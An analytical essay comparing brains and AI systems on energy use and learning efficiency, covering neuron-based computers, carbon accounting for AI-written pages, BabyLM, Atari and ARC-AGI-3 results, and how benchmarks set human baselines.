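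These are the company's own figures, but they are more useful than an extrapolation from biological tissue because they describe a complete working machine. Notebookcheck reports about 800,000 neurons per unit, while the system that played Doom reportedly had 200,000. Matching the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take between 107,500 and 430,000 CL1s, which would draw between 2.7 and 10.8 megawatts. The upper figure is about half of what Frontier uses.

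Nobody would build a brain that way, and a larger culture wouldn't need proportionally more electronics. Neuron count, like mass, is also a poor measure of useful work. The calculation still shows that the 20-watt figure applies to the evolved brain, with its blood supply and wiring, and that human neurons in a dish don't retain that efficiency.

Notebookcheck compares the rack's power use with that of a single Nvidia graphics chip, which it says draws an implausible 6,000 watts. Even with the right number, the comparison would ignore the difference in what the two machines do. The graphics chip can run a language model for many users at once, while the neurons have so far only played Pong and, clumsily, Doom.

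### Sharing out the cost of keeping cells alive

Anzà and colleagues used life-cycle assessment to examine what a sound comparison would need. This method adds up a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to waste and expresses them per functional unit, a set amount of the work the product does. They know of no peer-reviewed assessment of a complete computer that combines living tissue and silicon, and researchers have not yet agreed on a functional unit or on what to compare these computers with.

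Neural tissue can be compared with the whole brain, as well as with large AI models and neuromorphic chips. This comparison also makes the tissue look more efficient than it is. Most of the brain's 20 watts go on housekeeping, such as maintaining the balance of ions across cell membranes, so using less power than a whole brain is little evidence of efficient computation. One commercial group compared the brain's 20 watts with the 10 gigawatt-hours used to train a language model, but the first figure is a rate of energy use and the second is a total. Neuromorphic chips, the closest match to the tissue, use only about 10 to 24 trillionths of a joule per pulse event.

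The energy used per task also depends on how often the system is used, because the incubator runs whether or not the cells are working. A CL1 that runs at 25 watts for six months, about as long as the cells last, uses 110 kilowatt-hours. If it plays 20-minute sessions of Pong without a break, each session uses about 8 watt-hours. If it plays only one session in its life, that session accounts for all 110 kilowatt-hours, about 13,000 times as much. Both figures are correct, so an analyst has to publish the assumed workload along with the result.

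The cells also need to be grown before use. Anzà and colleagues want assessments to spread the burden of growing them over the system's lifetime output, and to report how the burden builds up over time. They also warn against the usual practice of ignoring inputs that make up less than 1% of a product's mass. Neural tissue depends on tiny amounts of signalling proteins, which manufacturers make in cell cultures at pharmaceutical purity and great expense.

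### A page of text

People and language models can do some of the same jobs, which makes them easier to compare. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating*, concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide equivalent per page than a human writer, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image than a human illustrator.

Most of the gap comes from how they charged emissions to the writer. They took a person's whole annual footprint, 15 tonnes for an American, and assigned part of it to writing according to the time spent. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes:

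$$\frac{15{,}000 \text{ kg}}{8{,}760 \text{ h}} \times \frac{250}{300} \text{ h} \approx 1.4 \text{ kg}$$

The estimate for ChatGPT assumes that OpenAI retrained the model from scratch every month, emitting 552 tonnes of CO2e each time, and served 10 million queries a day. Training then accounts for 1.84 grams per query and answering for 0.38 grams, or 2.2 grams in total. Monthly retraining is a pessimistic assumption, and a higher estimate of usage would have lowered the training emissions per query.

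The paper states a ratio of 1,100 for an American writer, but dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640. For an Indian resident, at 180 grams per page, it states 130, but dividing by 2.2 gives about 80. Even with these corrections, the machine's figure is far lower than either writer's.

Whether the human's emissions matter depends on what the model replaces. "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023), arguing that it should be compared to a human collaborator. But a human usually takes part in both cases. The paper estimates that an American who spends a minute typing a request and a few seconds waiting accounts for 30 grams of emissions, far more than the model does. Adding this to the machine's side cuts the human-to-machine ratio from 640 to about 43. Twenty minutes of checking and editing would cut it to between 2 and 3, unless the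 human-written page needed just as much editing.

Stefan Pauliuk, a specialist in life-cycle assessment, objected to the method in a blog post for the International Society for Industrial Ecology, *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. A person's annual footprint includes holiday flights, home heating and public services, and Pauliuk argues that none of these should be attributed to writing, though food and office space might be. The post also criticises the study for equating one AI-generated page with one human-written page, since people tend to generate several drafts with AI and keep one, and for leaving out some data-centre hardware. These criticisms of the calculation are fair, although Pauliuk still expects AI to do much better per page.

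Three members of the original team and a computer scientist revisited the question in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024). They used a narrower boundary for energy, counting only the electricity the writer used at home. By this measure, an American uses 0.85 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page, while Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, uses about 0.02, a ratio of 44. In India, where homes use much less electricity, the ratio is only 3.4.

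The Indian result is the best reason to distrust the method. The two writers spend the same time writing the page, and their brains draw the same power, but the American appears to need 13 times as much energy. The ratio mostly measures how much electricity people use at home.

A study of programming, *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion after drawing the boundary of what to count the other way. It found that coding with help from GPT-4 emitted 20 to 44 times as much carbon as coding by hand, about 33 times on average. For the programmer, it counted only the electricity to run a laptop, at about 4 watts. For half of the tasks, the assisted work didn't produce a full solution, so the two methods didn't produce the same output.

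The energy comparison for a 500-word page depends heavily on which of these boundaries is used. A person takes 100 minutes to write the page, and Llama-3-70B uses about 19.5 watt-hours to generate it. The food row assumes a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, an average of 97 watts.

| What the analyst charges to the writer | Energy per page | Writer's energy divided by the model's |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop at 4 watts, as in Cheung and colleagues | 7 Wh | 0.3 |
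| The brain, at 20 watts | 33 Wh | 1.7 |
| Home electricity in India | 66 Wh | 3.4 |
| A laptop at 75 watts, as in Tomlinson and colleagues | 125 Wh | 6.4 |
| Food, at 97 watts | 162 Wh | 8 |
| Home electricity in the US | 850 Wh | 44 |
| All energy used in the US, per person | 16,800 Wh | 860 |

The last row counts fuel at its source, which isn't quite comparable with electricity from a socket. Still, the ratios for a single page and a single model range from 0.3 to 860. The row for the brain alone comes closest to the original question, and there the machine uses less energy, by a factor of less than two. This assumes that the human's page and the machine's are equally good, which Ren and colleagues did not test.

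Energy use also depends on the model. Ren and colleagues measured a much smaller one, Gemma-2B, which needs about 1% of the energy for a response of the same length. *Greening GenAI* gives about 0.43 watt-hours for a prompt to GPT-4o and more than 33 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Inefficient data centres account for part of that gap. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), a benchmark of energy use across models, attributes DeepSeek's high emissions and water use partly to them.

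### Average cost and marginal cost

The ratios of 44 and 860 are based on average energy use, which spreads everything a person uses over everything the person does. Marginal energy use is the extra energy needed to write one more page, or the energy saved by not writing it. If an editor gives a page to a model instead, the writer still eats, heats a home and goes on holiday. The saving is at most the energy the laptop would have used during those 100 minutes, and there is none if the writer uses the laptop for something else. The model uses an additional 19.5 watt-hours. With an efficient laptop, the model therefore uses far less energy than the writer on average, but about three times as much as the laptop at the margin.

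Ren and colleagues defend their approach by analogy with wages. An employer pays for a worker's time, not just the calories burned while typing, and they argue that environmental accounts should likewise cover the worker's life during that time. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility for emissions, but it is no use for predicting them, because nearly all the energy attributed to the writer is still used when the writer stops writing.

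One more query to a model doesn't cause a training run, but a billion more may lead a company to build a data centre and train a successor. A forecast covering several years should include the energy used for both.

Hunner (2026), writing on a personal blog, estimated that a programmer's heavy use of AI coding agents takes about 1,300 watt-hours a day and emits 715 grams of carbon dioxide. By Tomlinson's method, eight hours of an American's time would emit almost 14 kilograms, so replacing a programmer with agents would appear to reduce emissions greatly. But programmers who use agents are still working, so the agents add about 1.6% to an average American's daily footprint. The agents also use nearly three times as much energy in a day as the programmer's brain. Hunner's figures are rough, but they describe real work, and they suggest that the energy gap between brains and computers is far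 smaller than a factor of a million.

### The energy it takes to train a human

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, brought this argument to a wide audience in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, when asked about AI's electricity use, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

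The food is easy to work out:

$$97 \text{ W} \times 20 \text{ years} \times 8{,}766 \text{ h/year} \approx 17 \text{ MWh}$$

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took an estimated 1,287 megawatt-hours to train, about as much energy as 76 people get from food between birth and the age of 20. Later models took far more. Cheung and colleagues assumed 50 gigawatt-hours for GPT-4, which equals the food energy of about 2,900 people over the same 20 years. Companies rarely publish such figures for current models, but if each chip draws a kilowatt including cooling, a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips would use 216 gigawatt-hours, or the food energy of about 12,700 people.

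These totals cover only the final training run. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use*, an article on research by Jacob Morrison and others, reports that development took 82% of the chip time used to create one family of models. If development took the same share for other models, their true totals would be more than five times as high.

Counting only food also leaves out most of the energy a person uses. By Ren and colleagues' figures, the average American accounts for 88,200 kilowatt-hours of energy of all kinds each year. Over a 20-year upbringing, that comes to 1,764 megawatt-hours, about 1.4 times the energy used to train GPT-3. If only food is counted, the upbringing takes 1/76 of GPT-3's training energy.

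Altman's argument is strongest on what happens after training, because a company can copy a model for all its users, while a person's education serves only that person's work. With 100 million users, the hypothetical 216-gigawatt-hour training run comes to about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per user, roughly the energy in a day's food. A person's 17 megawatt-hours, spread over 72,000 working hours, add about 240 watt-hours to each hour worked. Averaged over use, the model's training therefore takes much less energy than the person's.

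The conclusion reverses when only the additional energy is counted. A child eats just as much whether or not a machine later does their job, so the 17 megawatt-hours don't count. The training energy does, because the training run happens only if somebody wants the model. Additional energy is the relevant figure for the question Altman had been asked, which was about AI's demand for electricity.

Altman went further and included in a human's training the energy used in the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Language models learn from text that those people's descendants wrote, so if that energy counts toward a human's training, it counts toward a model's as well.

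Altman then proposed leaving out training and comparing the energy a person and a model each use to answer a question. He said AI had "probably" caught up on that measure. This is a better comparison, and the claim is plausible. In 2025 Altman had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about one minute. At that level, a model uses less energy than a brain on any question that takes a person more than a minute to answer equally well. At DeepSeek-R1's 33 watt-hours, the break-even time is about 100 minutes. But Altman's figure predates GPT-5 and its successors, and it is an average over all kinds of questions.

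### Must energy stop AI?

Because the brain uses little power, some writers have forecast that energy use will stop AI from progressing or force a move to another substrate. Smirnova and colleagues wrote in 2023 that high energy consumption prevents AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving, that large companies were beginning to reach the limits of machine learning, and that the growth in its energy use was unsustainable. Stiefel and Coggan made a similar forecast that year, estimating that a superintelligence would use $10^{15}$ watts.

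The claim about driving now looks wrong, since companies run driverless taxis in several cities with the computers on board. Stiefel and Coggan's ceiling was for a machine that surpasses people in general, so ordinary products can't refute it outright. But their method implies that matching one brain would take about $3 \times 10^{14}$ watts, while Hunner's agents, which do a good part of a programmer's work, averaged 54 watts. The agents don't do everything a brain does, but a method that overestimates the power needed for such demanding work by a factor of trillions is a poor basis for a ceiling on anything else.

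A fixed ratio between brain and machine energy use leaves out improvements in machine efficiency. BLOOM, an open model slightly larger than GPT-3, took 433 megawatt-hours to train, a third of GPT-3's total. Gemma-2B used a hundredth as much energy to write a page as a larger model released at about the same time, though its pages were probably not as good. Developers have used part of these gains for longer answers and longer reasoning, so energy per answer can rise even as energy per word falls. *Greening GenAI* cites an estimate of 3.91 watt-hours for a response of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), 13 times the figure for a standard prompt.

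Data centres' total energy demand is rising. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that they took about 2% of US energy use (evidently electricity) in 2018 and 4% in 2024, with projections of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. These figures include much computing besides AI. The projections imply that the share will grow by 14% to 32% a year from 2024. If that continued, data centres would need the country's entire supply at some point between the mid-2030s and about 2050. That won't happen, so the growth has to slow or the supply has to expand a great deal.

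In that sense Smirnova and colleagues were right that the trend can't continue forever. But the limit depends on how fast utilities can add power stations and grid connections, not on the brain's 20 watts. It limits growth in electricity use, so AI can keep improving as long as engineers keep getting more from each kilowatt-hour, although probably more slowly than with unlimited power.

Total energy use can be high even when each task uses little. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models emissions up to 2100 under weak climate policy and two economic scenarios. In the scenario where AI resembles earlier information technology, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, and AI's wider effects on the economy add another 12.8 billion. In the other scenario, computing adds 40.4 billion and the wider effects 21.2 billion. The exact numbers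 are unreliable because the projections extend so far ahead. The model also doesn't treat energy as a separate sector, so it can't test whether a shortage of electricity would hold AI back. Still, a forecaster who multiplied today's number of tasks by the energy saved per task would miss the extra activity.

A shortage of power does not favour living tissue in particular. Human intelligence can run on 20 watts, and a zebrafish larva hunts on a ten-millionth of a watt, so physics allows far more efficient machines than today's. If anything, this counts against a permanent energy limit. Engineers could pursue that efficiency in silicon, and Magliaro and Ahluwalia recommend copying the brain's architecture onto conventional hardware, which lasts longer and needs no incubator. To predict a switch to neurons, a forecaster would need to know how much energy a neuron computer uses to finish a task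 that customers want done, and nobody has published that number.

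## Do people need less data than machines to learn?

Human learning is much stronger evidence that biological systems need less data than machines than the neurons that played Pong in a dish. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, and an adult can pick up a video game in minutes. Some researchers have argued from such facts that AI will stay below human level until machines can learn from less data. Machines that start with no training do need more data than people, but by late 2026, models that had already been trained were learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful human player.

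### Sixty million words against trillions

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child in a talkative home hears about a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech about a tenth as many. A keen reader adds roughly 10 million words a year. Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude between these totals and the training data of models such as GPT-3, which learned from 500 billion tokens.

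Newer models have widened the gap. Leading American companies don't publish how much data they use to train their current models, but Alibaba says it trained Qwen3, an open model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens.

| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3 tokens per word | Qwen3 tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 83,000 | 6 million |
| Five-year-old in a talkative home | 60 million | 8,300 | 600,000 |
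| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 1,250 | 90,000 |

The Qwen3 column is 72 times the GPT-3 column because, over five years, developers collected more text and kept training because the models kept improving. The increase doesn't mean that models became worse at learning, since the size of a training set shows how much text a company chose to supply, not how much the model needed. Qwen3's training text also covers 119 languages and a great deal of computer code, so some of it is for skills that five-year-olds don't have.

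The same confusion affects a popular version of the comparison. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words, roughly the size of a large training set from a few years ago. The 92,000 years would be a fair estimate of the time needed to learn to talk only if a model needed all that text to talk like a child.

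Frank adds that some of the apparent gap may come from the tests. Researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of support.

### Bytes through the optic nerve

Children also see, touch things and take part in conversations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting sight reverses the comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumed that each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second:

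$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times (2 \times 10^{6}) \times 10 \text{ bytes/s} \approx 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

A large language model of the time had been trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes at two bytes per token, so the child had taken in about 50 times as much data. In later lectures LeCun assumed only one byte a second per fibre, which reduces the child's total to about $1.1 \times 10^{14}$ bytes, roughly the size of Qwen3's training text at three bytes per token.

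These figures measure the optic nerve's capacity, and most of what the nerve carries repeats what it carried a moment earlier. By this count, an hour looking at a bedroom ceiling provides as much data as an hour at a busy market. LeCun replied that repetition is useful because a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its input needs input with predictable parts. That may well be true of learning how objects move, but it does much less to explain the language gap, since children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn to talk.

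Social feedback is even harder to count. A parent who says "dog" just as a toddler points at one supplies only a few bytes, but does so when they are most useful. Frank suggests that such exchanges may partly explain why children learn so efficiently, and that training with human feedback may have helped ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation for a similar reason.

### Language models on a child's budget

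The BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests how good a language model can get when trained on roughly the number of words a child hears. The two main tracks limit training data to 10 million and 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round.

The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For the human baseline, 20 paid people judged 335 pairs each. They scored about 90% individually and 96% when the researchers combined their answers.

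*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the winners of the first three rounds and several related models. The best was GPT-BERT, a 2024 winner that learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million, and the 2025 winners did not beat it. The challenge is now in its fourth round, which includes a multilingual track.

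A score of 86% is about nine-tenths of the way from guessing to an individual person's score. The review estimates that a child has heard about 50 million words by age five, when the child's grammar is close to an adult's. GPT-BERT therefore came fairly close to the individual baseline with twice as many words as the child heard. If another tenfold increase in text added another five points, GPT-BERT would match that baseline at around 600 million words, or 12 times what the child heard. This is a rough extrapolation from two scores, but it suggests that the gap on this test is far smaller than the factor of 600,000 in the table.

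The word budget also leaves out some of the help these models receive:

- **Repetition.** The first two rounds set no limit on how often a model could go through its text, and later rounds allow ten passes. The 2025 winner in the larger track used all ten, so it processed a billion words, 20 times the five-year-old's total.
- **Text from larger models.** GPT-BERT took a third of its words from Cosmopedia, a collection that a much larger language model had written. That model's own training text doesn't count towards the budget.
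- **Richer text.** Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's words were speech addressed to children, and the rest included educational web pages.

Children remember and think over what they hear, so limiting a machine to one pass over the text may be too strict. But Bazin and colleagues point out that the organisers gave no evidence that a child's memories are equivalent to further passes.

The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from ordinary speech. A version of GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, whatever text it was trained on, and training on five times as many words did not help. More text of the same kind may not be enough to teach these models everything a child learns.

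Speech addressed to children has shown no consistent advantage over other text. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. On the harder constructions, however, GPT-2 did better after training on a child-oriented collection, most of it transcribed speech, than on Wikipedia. Some of the benefit children get from conversation may depend on things a transcript omits, such as who is talking and what they are pointing at. *Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* tested whether GPT-2 would make the mistakes children make if it were limited to something like a child's mental capacity and experience, and found that its language still wasn't childlike. A model that matched a child's score with a child's amount of data might still have learned in a different way.

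### How much training did evolution do?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that animals owe much of their ability to their genes. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. On this view, training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, so a count of the words a child hears leaves out most of the equivalent training.

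The usual reply is that the genome is too small to store much learned detail, and Zador's own figures support it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. Listing the target of each of the brain's $10^{14}$ connections would take about 37 bits per connection:

$$\frac{37 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits}}{6 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits}} \approx 600{,}000$$

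The full wiring diagram is therefore about 600,000 times too large to fit in the genome. GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, would fill more than 400 genomes. Evolution can't have given a baby a vocabulary or the equivalent of a trained model's weights.

But it could have given the baby a very good way of learning. Zador's conclusion is that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain, and a short set of rules can make a large difference to how much experience a learner needs. The code that trains an artificial network is much smaller than a genome, yet better algorithms have cut the experience that game-playing programs need by a factor of hundreds. The size of the genome limits how many facts a baby can inherit, but says little about how efficiently it can learn. (Some forecasters have tried to estimate the computation evolution used, which is a separate question.)

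There are then two reasonable ways to match people with machines. An infant resembles an untrained network because an earlier process has fixed the structure and learning rules of each, but neither has any experience. An adult resembles a pretrained model because both bring a great deal of experience to a new task.

It is hard to find a test that suits both infants and untrained networks. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles and no other data. After an hour and a half on one graphics card, the network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first ARC test. This is impressively efficient for a machine, but infants can't take the test, and the adults who take it have years of prior experience.

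Comparing an adult with a pretrained model is more practical. It measures how much new experience each needs to do an unfamiliar task, which an employer choosing between them would want to know. It doesn't measure what it took to produce either one.

### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Early comparisons of people and machines in games usually set an experienced adult against an untrained network. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online to play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. The researchers compared them with DDQN, an improved version of the DQN program.

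In all four games, people took a few minutes to exceed the scores DDQN reached after 46 and 115 hours of play. In two of them, Frostbite and Venture, people also did better in 15 minutes than DDQN did in 920 hours, about 3,700 times as long. The team picked these two games because people outperform the program at them, and the other two because the program eventually outperforms people.

In three of the games, people also reached the score of a professional tester who had practised for two hours. This comparison favours the newcomers, because the study used each person's best score so far but the tester's average over 20 attempts. Tsividis and colleagues called the comparisons with 46 and 115 hours unfair, because people start with a working visual system, while DDQN has to learn to see.

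Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people's existing knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door, then changed its appearance without changing its structure. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
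| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Real objects hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| Each platform and ladder given a different texture | 7.6 minutes |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people moved almost at random and died about 40 times before finishing. So many gave up that the team had to raise the pay, and because the least persistent players dropped out, the 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty. General expectations, like expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating and similar things to behave alike, mattered more than specific knowledge, such as what a key is for.

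But prior knowledge may not account for the whole gap. The platform game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the team compared people with a program on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Changing the graphics therefore reduced people's advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. The players still knew how gravity works and what a video game is, and nobody has found a way to remove that knowledge.

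Machines then needed much less data. According to Synced (2022), DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames. A successor, MEME, did it with 390 million. At 60 frames a second, the playing time fell from about 42 years to about 75 days.

Other researchers limited their programs to about two hours of practice per game, the same as the professional tester. In 2021 EfficientZero became the first program to pass the tester's median score across 26 games with this much practice. It learns to predict what will happen in the game and uses those predictions to plan. BBF reached a similar level in 2023 without planning, by using a larger network and training on each stored experience many times. Both programs use extra computation to learn more from each frame, much as BabyLM entrants do with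 repeated passes. A program can also score well on average across many games while still being far worse than people at some of them.

These Atari results are now dated. More recent evidence comes from general-purpose models, which learn a new game by reasoning about what they have seen so far, without any change to their weights.

### Six months from under 1% to nearly 100%

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, compares adults with pretrained models. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes relative to people, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people take, by which point it could earn at most 4% for the level.

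A score of 100% is therefore a demanding standard, and a typical member of the public would fall below it. ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 people in San Francisco and kept only games that at least two of the ten people who tried them had finished. Its statement that humans can solve all the games means that at least two people solved each one. The baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who failed to finish that level.

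In March 2026 the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the new model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 100%. Its score with the standard set-up was 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

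| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The set-up, or harness, is the software that passes information between the game and the model. In the standard version, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after every action. The adapted version uses features available to all OpenAI customers to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and to condense a long history instead of cutting it off.

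The dispute over which set-up to use began before GPT-6. The Decoder reports that OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the loss of its reasoning and argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding technology as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that a single standard set-up allows a fair comparison between companies.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the adapted set-up seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The scores also suggest that memory was the main obstacle in the standard set-up. As *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* in The Next Web points out, the two versions differ only in the software around the same weights. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up and 35.2% in the standard one. Its standard score fell to 17.5% with reasoning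 set to low, perhaps because a model that can't reason in private writes more of its working in the notes it keeps.

Some set-ups do give a model an unfair advantage. Before launch, ARC Prize Foundation tested one that researchers had designed around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but left it at 0% on a different game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with another model or setting and kept the better result, whereas each person had only one attempt. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is stronger evidence because it came from games that ARC Prize keeps private and from a set-up that OpenAI had not designed for the test.

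In the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that the model surpassed people by this measure. By November, its results table also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

The count of actions still leaves out money and earlier training. The best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The cost of pretraining isn't included either. Developers could also have trained their models on large numbers of invented games of the same kind, which the ARC Prize Foundation regards as a form of overfitting and tries to discount.

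But high scores no longer require a leading company's resources. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with an open model, a single graphics card and nine hours of running time. It tested ideas about each game in short bursts of actions and wrote the confirmed rules to files. The system was built for the contest, unlike the set-up OpenAI offers its customers.

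### Will a need for data keep AI below people?

Several people have forecast that the gap between people and machines will persist. LeCun argued in 2024 that models trained on text alone would never reach human level because they lack a child's experience of the physical world. Khajehnejad and colleagues, who ran the Pong comparison, suggested that scale alone would not make machines as efficient as living neurons. ARC Prize made the most testable prediction. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that AI would still need more actions than people, even when it could solve the games.

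Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that larger language models need fewer tokens to predict text with a given accuracy, which suggested that making models larger would itself help them learn more from the same amount of data. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cited the 99.9% score in declaring, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun.

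ARC Prize's prediction failed within six months of the launch, by its own account. Models that solve these games now generally take about as many moves as people, or fewer. AI researchers had been less pessimistic about Atari games. In a 2016 survey, they gave a 50% chance that within five years a program would beat human novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of play. EfficientZero reached that level in 2021, within the five years, but used two hours of play.

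The forecasters who expected a permanent barrier were right that training a model takes far more data than raising a child. BabyLM suggests that this is still true, though by a smaller factor than the raw word counts imply. But these forecasters wrongly assumed that a system that needs a lot of data to train must also need a lot of data for each new task. GPT-6 Astra was almost certainly trained on far more text than any person could read, and it then learned unfamiliar games in half the usual number of moves. Heavy pretraining may have made this possible, much as years of ordinary experience helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' game.

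A need for data could still hold AI back where there is little relevant experience to train on. Frank warned in 2023 that developers might run out of high-quality text. Robots, which gather experience slowly, face a similar problem. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

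ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that question. Its games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and people's attempts lasted a median of 7.4 minutes. A new employee learns a job over months, from colleagues, occasional feedback and mistakes that may go unnoticed for weeks. To test whether models can do that with as little experience as a person, researchers would need to observe both doing the same unfamiliar job for a long time and count the corrections each needed.

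## What does a human-level score show?

GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 by using fewer moves than a typical successful player from the general public. Other tests compare models with low-paid crowdworkers, a single games tester or the best player in the world, and writers describe all of these results as "human-level". On one Atari game, the same program scores six times the human level or a fifth of it, depending on whose score is used as the human level. Some tests have instead made models look much less able than they were.

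### How researchers make a human baseline

To make a human baseline, researchers have to decide whom to recruit, how to train and pay them, how much time to allow, and how to combine their answers into one score. These decisions can vary a lot even within one benchmark. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, has ten tasks that test understanding of English. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced where its human scores came from.

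| Task | People and hourly pay | Questions they answered | How answers became one score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | Annotators who were not dictionary specialists, pay not given | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individual scores | 80.0 |
| Questions about several sentences of text | Four native speakers, pay not given | All 166 | Majority vote | 81.8 |
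| Does one sentence follow from another? | Workers who passed a qualifying round, $17 | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five | 93.6 |
| Six other tasks | Crowdworkers who scored at or above the median in training, $23.75 | 100 per task | Majority vote of five | 76.6 to 100 |

For the tenth task, a reading test that needs some common sense, 2,257 crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour.

The method of combining answers can matter as much as the choice of people. Suppose that five people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are right:

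$$10 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2^2 + 5 \times 0.8^4 \times 0.2 + 0.8^5 \approx 0.94$$

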